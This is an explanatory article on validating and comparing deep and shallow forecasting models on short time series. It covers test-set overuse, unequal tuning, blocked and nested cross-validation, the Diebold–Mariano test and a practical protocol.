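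A whole field can also overuse a test set. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, describe how researchers compare long-horizon forecasting models on the same few data sets and four horizons, and count small reductions in average error as progress. They ask what has improved when a model lowers the mean squared error by 0.003. If many teams try new designs on one test period and publish the ones that win, the published errors will be too low even if every team runs its final model only once.

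*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found that tuning every model on the test set instead of on validation data barely changed their ranking. In one comparison, only two models changed places. Tuning only one side of a comparison on the test set changed the order more.

That result is consistent with the arithmetic. If every model has the same number of attempts and the same noise, picking the best result lowers each model's reported error by roughly the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But the study measured accuracy rather than forecast error, and its result does not guarantee that the biases will cancel on a short series. They did not cancel in the comparison by Sun and colleagues. Even if the ranking stays the same, the reported errors are too low, which matters to anyone who needs to know how large the errors will be.

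### Unequal tuning

Researchers can also create a false win by tuning one model more carefully than another, even if they never misuse the test set. This can favour either deep or shallow models. In the Irish electricity study, researchers reset the linear model's penalty every day but chose the networks' settings every three months. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) lets exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta select their form automatically for each series, but lists one fixed configuration for boosted trees and for each network.

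More often, researchers put less effort into the baseline than into the new model. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts that take planned interventions into account, fitted its regression baselines with default settings. A little tuning, including adding features based on past values of the target, raised their skill by 7 to 9 points. The tuned versions were chosen using the test set, so the paper does not accept them as valid baselines, and the true gain is probably smaller. Still, the experiment shows that an untuned baseline can exaggerate a new model's lead.

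One remedy is to try the same number of settings for each model. *Decomposing Rank Reversals under Temporal Nonstationarity* (2026) tries eight for every tuned model. For ridge regression, these are penalties between 0.0001 and 1,000,000. For a feedforward network, they are the eight combinations of two learning rates, two strengths of weight decay and two rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training.

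Trying eight candidates for each model does not make the tuning entirely equal. Several of the eight penalties may give almost the same forecasts, while the eight networks may differ considerably, so picking the best can help the networks more, through both real improvement and luck. The eight networks also cover a much smaller share of their possible designs. Cawley and Talbot therefore recommend comparing each model together with the method for choosing its settings.

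### Choosing climate models by cross-validation

Seasonal climate forecasters have very little data, since each year provides only one monsoon or one winter. They often use cross-validation so that every year can serve as test data. Each model's score is then a fair estimate if the forecaster planned to use only that model. But if the forecaster compares many models and keeps the one with the best score, they have used the same years both to choose the model and to test it.

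*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) refers to prominent cases in which researchers used cross-validated scores to select among candidate models, which inflated the reported skill. It cites a 2009 paper by Timothy DelSole and Jagadish Shukla on artificial skill from screening predictors.

As with inputs chosen on the whole series, chance correlations can be large when there are so few years. The correlation between a useless forecast and 30 independent yearly outcomes has a standard deviation of about 0.19, so the expected correlation of the best of 20 unrelated useless forecasts is about 0.35. According to training slides from IRI, a climate research institute at Columbia University, cross-validation only slightly reduces the high correlation of a predictor chosen from the entire data set. The slides list reporting only the best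 of several cross-validated models as a separate mistake.

Bürger (2019), in *Artificial skill in monsoon onset prediction*, criticises two methods for forecasting the start of the Indian monsoon. The Indian Meteorological Department defined and checked its model on overlapping data, so the reported correlation of 0.78 was probably too high. The other method's developers had claimed to predict the onset two weeks earlier than others could, but their forecasts had a correlation of only 0.24 with the observed dates.

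Aitken and colleagues propose that forecasters disclose which years they used to select a model and how many models they considered. Readers can then at least estimate the bias.

### When tuning is legitimate

Tuning is still useful, since some of the winner's lead on validation data is usually real. It is legitimate if the forecaster then measures the chosen model's error on a separate test set. The search does not bias that error, no matter how many models the forecaster tried.

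*Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) follows this rule. It tunes its models only on data from before 2019, refits the chosen versions on data from 2012 to 2018, and tests them on data from 2019 to 2021. On a short record, a forecaster can repeat the tuning inside each round of cross-validation, which is called nested validation.

A test set gives no protection when a researcher returns to it after every failure. Mathematical Investor's *FAQs on backtest overfitting* gives the example of a test with a 5 percent chance of passing a worthless strategy. After 20 tries, one worthless strategy should pass on average, and if the tries are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 64 percent. Bailey and colleagues object more broadly that a test set gives no protection because it doesn't account for how many models the researcher tried beforehand,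 but this is too strong for a test set that the researcher uses once.

It is also hard to prove that nobody looked at the test data. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that six months later they would publish its results on prices that did not yet exist.

A separate test removes the bias but not the noise. In the 18-day example with a correlation of 0.9 between models, the difference between two models' test errors has a standard error of about 0.4 megawatts. A real improvement of 5 percent, or 0.5 megawatts, would be barely larger than this standard error.

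## How should a model be validated on a short series?

Eighteen test days are too few to tell which of two similar models is more accurate. A forecaster can get more test days from the same record by splitting it several times and averaging the errors. But each extra split either leaves less data for training or lets the model train on data from after the test days.

### Ways of splitting a record

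In this diagram, each line is one round of fitting and testing, and each character is one twelfth of a record, in time order. The forecaster trains on the parts marked T, chooses settings on those marked V, measures the error on those marked E, and leaves out those marked with dots.

```
Single split                  TTTTTTTTTEEE

Rolling origin,               TTTTTTEE....
growing training set          TTTTTTTTEE..
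                              TTTTTTTTTTEE

Rolling origin,               TTTTTTEE....
sliding training set          ..TTTTTTEE..
                              ....TTTTTTEE

Ordinary cross-validation     ETTTETTTTTET
                              TTETTTTETETT
                              TETTTETTTTTE
                              TTTETTETETTT

Blocked cross-validation      EEETTTTTTTTT
                              TTTEEETTTTTT
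                              TTTTTTEEETTT
                              TTTTTTTTTEEE

Blocked, with gaps            EEE.TTTTTTTT
                              TT.EEE.TTTTT
                              TTTTT.EEE.TT
                              TTTTTTTT.EEE

Nested, first origin only     TTVV........
                              TTTTVV......
                              TTTTTTEE....
```

A single time-ordered split needs only one fit per model. One unusual month in the test period can decide the result.

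Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the forecast from several dates, called origins. The forecaster fits the model on the data up to the first origin, forecasts the next H values, records the errors, then moves to the next origin and fits again. The training set can either grow to include all past data or slide forward, dropping the oldest data at each step so that every fit uses the same amount. No model trains on data from after its test period, but the earliest data is never used for testing.

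Ordinary K-fold cross-validation shuffles the rows into K equal groups and tests on each group in turn.

Blocked cross-validation uses K unbroken stretches of time as folds instead of shuffled rows. Most test rows then have no near-duplicate in the training set, but rows at the edges of a block still do. Leaving a gap of L + H − 1 rows on each side of the test block removes this overlap, because windows that start at least L + H steps apart share no values. Two years of daily data with L = 28 and H = 7 give 696 rows. With five blocks, the gaps around a middle block remove 68 of about 557 training rows, or 12 percent. For the 90-day hourly record with L = 168 and H = 24, the gaps remove 24 percent of the training rows.

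A gap keeps the blocks from sharing values, but they may still depend on each other if, for example, a cold spell lasts longer than the gap. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) advises making the gap long enough that observations on either side are independent. On a short record of a persistent series, a gap that long may leave very little data for training.

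Another variant, modified cross-validation, keeps the shuffling but drops every training row that is too close to any test row. This is impractical with long windows. In the two-year example with ten groups, a training row is kept only if none of the 68 nearest rows is in the test group. The probability is about 0.9⁶⁸, or less than 0.1 percent, so on average less than one training row would remain.

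Nested validation separates choosing the settings from measuring the error. In each outer round, an inner loop tries the candidate settings using only that round's training data. The forecaster then refits the model with the best settings on all of that training data and measures its error on the outer test block. Because each round repeats the search and may choose different settings, the outer errors estimate how well the tuning procedure works, not how well one fixed set of settings works.

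The percentages in the table refer to the diagram.

| Method | Data used per fit | Data tested | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single split | 75% | 25% | The last stretch is typical of the future |
| Growing training set | 50–83% | 50% | Old data are still relevant |
| Sliding training set | 50% | 50% | The chosen training length suits the series |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 75% | 100% | Errors are uncorrelated and the process is stable |
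| Blocked cross-validation | 75% | 100% | The process is stable and dependence matters only near the edges |
| Blocked, with gaps | 58–67% | 100% | The process is stable and dependence ends within the gap |
| Nested, growing training set | 50–83% after tuning | 50% | The inner test blocks are a good guide to the outer ones |

### When ordinary cross-validation is valid

Shuffling the rows is not always wrong. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that ordinary K-fold cross-validation can be used for forecasting models under these conditions:

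- The model is purely autoregressive, so its only inputs are past values of the series.
- The series is stationary.
- The model's errors are uncorrelated. This is usually the case if the model includes every lag that matters, even if it also includes some that don't.

This result assumes uncorrelated errors, so it is compatible with the damage that shuffling did in the ship and temperature examples. When errors are uncorrelated, copying the error in a neighbouring training row does not help a flexible model.

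But many practical forecasts do not meet these conditions. Forecasts several steps ahead have correlated errors, and a model with weather inputs is not purely autoregressive. The result is therefore most useful for one-step-ahead forecasts that use only the series' own past values.

In that setting, too many lags are safer than too few. *lassopack* (2019), which describes a software package for penalised regression, points out that K-fold cross-validation still works for an autoregression that overfits, as long as nothing else is badly wrong with the model. With too few lags, part of the pattern stays in the errors and makes them correlated.

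Forecasters can check for correlated residuals with a function in *CVar*, by Caceres and Hyndman, which cross-validates an autoregressive model and applies a Ljung–Box test for correlation over a range of lags. If the test finds any, the cross-validated error may be too low and the forecaster should not use it. On a short series, however, the test can easily miss a real correlation. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes an alternative form of cross-validation for correlated errors, which tests on one observation at a time and leaves the l observations on each side of it out of the training data.

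Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, objects that some bias remains even when the errors are uncorrelated. Let μᵢ be the best possible forecast of observation i, εᵢ the noise, and mᵢ the forecast from a model trained without row i. The squared test error is then

(μᵢ − mᵢ)² + εᵢ² + 2(μᵢ − mᵢ)εᵢ

Cross-validation ranks models correctly on average if the last term averages zero. The term does average zero when the rows are independent, because mᵢ does not depend on εᵢ. In an autoregression, leaving out row i does not remove εᵢ from the training data, because the value that contains εᵢ is an input in the following rows. The last term can therefore have a nonzero average, which may differ between models and change their ranking.

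The bias disappears as the series gets longer, so it matters most on short series, for which Lusompa suggests blocked methods. He does not measure how large the bias is. Bergmeir and colleagues found in simulations that ordinary cross-validation estimated the error more accurately than a single split did, so the bias was evidently too small to cancel cross-validation's advantages there.

### Estimating the error of one model

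Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 validation methods on simulated and real series. They used each method to estimate the one-step-ahead error of a rule-based regression model from the first 70 percent of each series. They then refitted the model on that 70 percent and measured its actual error on the rest. They ranked the methods by how close their estimates came to the actual error.

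The simulated series came from three stationary processes, with 1,000 series of 200 values for each. The winner depended on the process:

- For an autoregression on three lags, the best method was a growing training set with a gap before each test block. The single split was the worst.
- For a moving average process, blocked cross-validation with gaps was the best, and the methods with growing or sliding training sets were the worst.
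- For a seasonal process based on monthly accidental deaths in the United States, the methods had similar ranks.

The real data were 62 series of 949 to 3,000 values. Repeated holdout was the best method overall, followed by the single split. Repeated holdout picks ten random dates, and for each one it trains on the 60 percent of the data before the date and tests on the 10 percent after it. On the 31 series that a statistical test classified as stationary, ordinary cross-validation was best, followed by repeated holdout. On the 31 non-stationary series, repeated holdout and the single split were best, and ordinary cross-validation was among the worst. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while the time-ordered methods tended to overestimate it.

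A likely reason for the optimism is that a test block in the middle of a record has training data on both sides, which makes it easier to predict than the future if the process changes gradually. The time-ordered methods train on less data than the final model does, which tends to raise their errors.

These results are only a rough guide to short records. The period used to measure the actual error came directly after the single split's test data, which gives that method an advantage if the series drifts. Many of the series were hourly, and 3,000 hourly values cover only 125 days, less than one yearly cycle. The researchers found no noticeable effect on the accuracy of the estimates when they varied the length of the simulated series from 100 to 3,000 values.

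Repeated holdout can leave part of the year untested, which is a drawback for seasonal data. On a two-year record, the first possible test day is day 439, so all ten test periods fall in the last 292 days and none covers the other ten weeks of the year.

Schnaubelt simulated autoregressions whose coefficients, average level or noise changed over time, and compared each validation method's error estimate with the error on the last 20 percent of the series. Cross-validation was the most accurate when the process was stable. But even fairly small changes often gave it the largest bias and variance, and the time-ordered methods did better. On US stock data, the choice between the two approaches changed the error estimate by about 10 percent.

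Schnaubelt's main simulations used 10,000 observations per series, so they are not direct evidence about short records, but they do explain a disagreement in the literature. In *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, Bergmeir and Benítez proposed blocked cross-validation as the standard procedure, but Schnaubelt notes that their conclusions were limited to stationary series.

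### Choosing between models

A validation method can underestimate error and still identify the better model. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, therefore tested separately how well validation methods select models. They used 3,111 real series, most of them daily series from the M4 competition with at least 500 values. Each of ten validation methods chose among 50 models of 11 types, including linear regressions, random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks. The researchers then checked which of the 50 was most accurate on the last 30 percent of each series.

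The table shows how often seven of the methods picked the best model, and each method's median loss. Loss is how much higher the chosen model's RMSE was than the best model's.

| Validation method | Picked the best model (%) | Loss, series under 1,000 values (%) | Loss, longer series (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked cross-validation | 10 | 1.34 | 0.25 |
| Blocked, with gaps | 10 | 1.28 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 9 | 1.30 | 0.29 |
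| Growing training set | 9 | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| Repeated holdout | 8 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| Sliding training set | 7 | 1.70 | 0.28 |
| Single split | 7 | 2.25 | 0.51 |

The success rate of 7 to 10 percent looks low, though picking at random would find the best model only 2 percent of the time. The best model was hard to identify because many of the 50 candidates were almost equally accurate, and the one that ranked first did so partly by luck in the test period. The losses, which are more informative than the success rate, were about five times as large on the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 values as on the longer ones.

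The single split was clearly the worst choice on short series. Its losses also varied widely, with an interquartile range of 5.77 percentage points, so they were large on some series. The other methods differed little from one another. The sliding training set had the next highest loss, probably because each model learned from only a tenth of the available data.

Ordinary cross-validation was about as good as the best methods for choosing a model. In the 2020 version of the study of error estimates, which covered 174 real series, it had been the worst method for estimating error. The results differ because estimating error requires low bias, while choosing a model requires only ranking the models in the correct order. A bias that affects every model equally doesn't change that order, but noise in the differences between models can.

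For example, suppose two models have true errors of 10 and 10.5. An unbiased validation method that measures the difference between these errors with a standard error of 0.6 will pick the better model about 80 percent of the time. A second method makes both errors look 20 percent too low, but measures their difference with a standard error of 0.2. It will pick the better model about 98 percent of the time, although it does not show how large the errors will be.

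This reasoning fails if the bias differs between models. A shuffled split favours models flexible enough to copy near-duplicates, so it can bias the choice between a deep model and a shallow one. Cerqueira and colleagues forecast one step ahead from past values, where shuffling does the least damage, so their result does not justify shuffling when comparing an LSTM with a linear regression over a 24-hour horizon. Blocked cross-validation with gaps had a similar loss and is less likely to bias the comparison.

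A smaller study suggests that shuffling leads to poor choices of model. Hassanat and Altarawneh (2026), in *EASYRESEARCH*, used the first 70 percent of 15 short series to choose a model and the last 30 percent to measure its error. The models chosen with rolling origins had errors 14 percent lower on average than those chosen with shuffled cross-validation. On five simulated random walks, where persistence is the best possible forecast, shuffled cross-validation picked a machine learning model every time.

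However, the shuffled procedure could choose only among machine learning models, so it had to pick one on every random walk. The rolling-origin procedure could also choose exponential smoothing, Theta and naive forecasts. On five of the seven real series where both procedures chose a machine learning model, they chose the same one. Much of the 14 percent may therefore come from the wider choice of models.

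Testing a model on a held-out final period removes a source of bias, but the error estimate is still noisy when that period is short. In the study, shuffled cross-validation underestimated the error by 19 percent on average, while estimates from a held-out final period averaged within 1.5 percent of the true error. On a single series, however, the final-period estimate was typically wrong by a factor of 1.46, hardly better than the factor of 1.48 for shuffled cross-validation. The difference in bias between the two methods was not statistically significant with only 15 series.

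### Two years of daily data

Suppose a forecaster has 730 daily values of electricity demand and uses a look-back window of 28 days (L = 28) to forecast the next 7 (H = 7). The first year gives 365 − 28 − 7 + 1 = 331 training pairs. Moving the forecast origin forward a week at a time, from the end of day 365 to the end of day 722, gives 52 origins. Their forecasts cover days 366 to 729 without overlapping, with 13 forecasts in each quarter of the year.

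A growing training set contains 12 months of data at the first origin and almost 24 at the last, so the average error mixes results for different amounts of data. A sliding set of 365 days always contains each season once and is therefore better for measuring a model's accuracy with one year of data.

This design has no validation set. For the seasons to match fully, the training, validation and test sets must each cover a whole year, and they cannot share any days. That takes three annual cycles, or 1,095 days. With two, the forecaster has to give something up:

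- **Tuning.** The forecaster fixes all the settings in advance, or uses a formula such as the Akaike criterion that needs no validation data. This suits exponential smoothing and penalised regression better than networks.
- **Season matching in validation.** The forecaster tunes on the last 13 weeks of the first year. If the record starts in January, only October to December influence the settings.
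- **Time order in validation.** The forecaster tunes with blocked cross-validation inside the first year. Every season then affects the settings, but each test block comes from a time of year that is mostly missing from its training data.
- **The final test.** The forecaster tunes on the second year and reports the lowest error from that year. This can still identify a good model, but the reported error is too low.

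Blocked cross-validation in the first year and rolling origins in the second look like the best compromise for comparing deep and shallow models. With six blocks of about 55 rows and gaps of 34 rows, holding out a middle block leaves about 208 rows for training. The forecaster can use the same blocks to choose how many passes through the data a network needs, then train for that number of passes at every origin in the second year. Because the cross-validation rounds use less training data than the final fits, the chosen penalties may be somewhat too strong, or the stopping somewhat too early.

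Training a network with ten seeds at each of 52 weekly origins takes 520 runs. Refitting every four weeks reduces this to 130. The forecaster should then refit the shallow model on the same schedule, so that both models have equally recent data.

Even this design tests only one winter and one summer. It can show that a model handled each season of that year, but not how much its accuracy varies from year to year.

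### Six months of data

Six months of daily data (182 days) give 148 training pairs with the same window and horizon, but only five that do not overlap. Training on the first 13 weeks leaves 13 weekly forecast origins for testing. If the record starts in January, every test forecast falls between April and June.

Tuning shortens the test period further. The forecaster could validate on six of the 13 weeks and test on the other seven, but seven weeks are enough to detect only a very large difference between models. If the weekly differences between two models' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of s, then to be significant at the 5 percent level, the average difference must exceed 0.28s with 52 weeks, 0.60s with 13 and 0.92s with seven. With six months of data, it may be better to use a model with no settings to tune and keep all 13 weeks for testing.

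A zero-shot model needs only 28 days of history before its first forecast, so a forecaster could test it from 22 weekly origins. A comparison with a trained model should still use the 13 origins that both can forecast from.

| Claim | Does six months of data support it? |
|---|---|
| The model's error was 8 percent lower than the seasonal naive forecast's between April and June | Yes, with the number of forecasts and the uncertainty |
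| The model is a reasonable choice for the next few weeks | Yes, provisionally, if conditions stay similar |
| The model has learned the weekly pattern | Yes, for this part of the year, if it beats a baseline without that pattern |
| The model's error over the next year will be about the same | No, because most of the year is missing |
| The model will also beat the baseline in winter | No, because the test contains no winter |
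| Demand is falling from year to year | No, because trend and season are inseparable |
| Deep models need more than six months of data | No, because this is one series in one season |

### Testing the difference between two forecasts

Two models that forecast the same days share much of their luck, so a forecaster should test the differences between their errors, not compare two separate averages. The usual method is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano introduced in 1995. Let dᵢ be the first model's loss minus the second's for forecast i, where the loss is, for example, the absolute or squared error. With n forecasts, the statistic is

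DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

where d̄ is the average difference. V is the variance of the differences with an allowance for their dependence:

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here γ₀ is the ordinary variance of the differences, γₖ is their covariance at a distance of k forecasts, and h is the horizon in steps between forecasts. If a forecaster makes a new forecast every day for the value seven days ahead, the errors overlap in time, so V includes covariances up to six days apart. On a short series, Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, also applies a correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold. It multiplies the statistic by

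√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n]

and compares the result with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

The two-year example has 52 weekly forecasts, with one average loss per week. Suppose the average difference is 0.3 megawatts and the standard deviation is 1.0. If the weeks are independent, the standard error is 1.0/√52 = 0.139 and the statistic is 2.16, which is significant at the 5 percent level. If neighbouring weeks instead have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because hot spells last more than a week, then V = 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 and the statistic falls to 1.71, or 1.66 with the correction for h = 2. The p-value is then about 0.10, so the difference is no longer significant.

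The weekly forecasts in this example do not overlap, so the usual rule would include no covariances. A forecaster should therefore check the differences for correlation that lasts longer than the horizon. The estimate of V is noisy on a short test set and can be negative, in which case the forecaster needs an estimator that gives distant covariances less weight.

Gogas measured how much the test protects against false wins. For each design, he simulated 100 series of 300 months, with a test set of 60 months, and trained ten models on each series. In one design the target was a random walk, so no model could truly beat persistence. In two others, the predictors explained 5 or 30 percent of the variance of the monthly change. The table shows the percentage of cases that counted as a success under different rules.

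| Rule for declaring a success | Random walk | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best of ten models on the test set beats persistence | 32 | 49 | 87 |
| The model chosen on training data beats persistence | 25 | 41 | 81 |
| The same, with a significant Diebold–Mariano test | 0 | 5 | 36 |
| The same, with a significant Clark–West test | 7 | 23 | 85 |

The Diebold–Mariano test removed the false successes but also missed most of the real ones. With 60 test points, a non-significant result does not show that two models are equally accurate. The test is especially likely to miss a real difference when one model contains the other as a special case, as an autoregression can contain persistence. The Clark–West test adjusts for the noise from a larger model's extra parameters, so it detected many more real signals. But it gave a false success on 13 percent of the series when the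 predictors were also random walks, so Gogas uses it only as supporting evidence.

### A protocol for a short series

1. **Choose the baselines before training anything.** For seasonal data, these should include persistence, the seasonal naive forecast and an average of recent cycles. A high R² is no substitute for a baseline. On Gogas's random walks, the chosen model had a test R² of at least 0.5 in 92 percent of the series, although nothing could beat persistence.

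2. **Repeat all preprocessing inside each fold.** This includes scaling, filling gaps, removing outliers and choosing inputs. Gogas selected predictors from 120 columns of pure noise with 80 rows of data. Selecting them once on all the training rows gave a cross-validated score of 0.77 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while selecting them again inside each fold gave 0.42. For forecasts h steps ahead, the forecaster should also drop the last h − 1 training rows before each test period, because their targets would not be known yet. Whether to forecast levels or changes belongs in this step too. On 59 monthly M4 series, switching to changes lowered the chosen model's MASE at 12 months from 2.21 to 1.31.

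3. **Give every model the same chance to be tuned.** The deep and shallow models should have the same validation data, information and number of candidate settings. The forecaster should report how many candidates each model had, including the ones that failed. If one model retunes every month, the others should as well.

4. **Train each network with several seeds.** The forecaster should report the mean error and its spread, not the best run. If the plan is to average the networks' forecasts in practice, that average should be one of the models in the comparison. The forecaster has to decide this before the final test.

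5. **Report errors and skill by season.** Each figure needs the number of forecasts behind it. With 13 forecasts per season, a change in ranking from one season to the next may be chance, but an average over the year could hide a model that fails every winter.

6. **Run one final test.** The forecaster fixes the models, settings and error measure, and then uses the test set once. Gogas's forecasts of US unemployment show why this takes discipline. The linear models that he had chosen on data up to 2010 did 9 to 35 percent worse than persistence on later data, which included the sudden rise in April 2020. Boosted trees did 19 percent better than persistence at 12 months, but he had not chosen them. He treats their result as a hypothesis for new data, because a test that allowed for all ten models gave a p-value of 0.12.

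7. **Test the paired differences.** The forecaster compares the chosen deep model with the chosen shallow model, and each of them with the best baseline from the validation data, using a Diebold–Mariano test that allows for dependence. The report should give the average difference and a confidence interval as well as the p-value. If the interval includes both a useful improvement and a useful loss, the record is too short to decide between the models.
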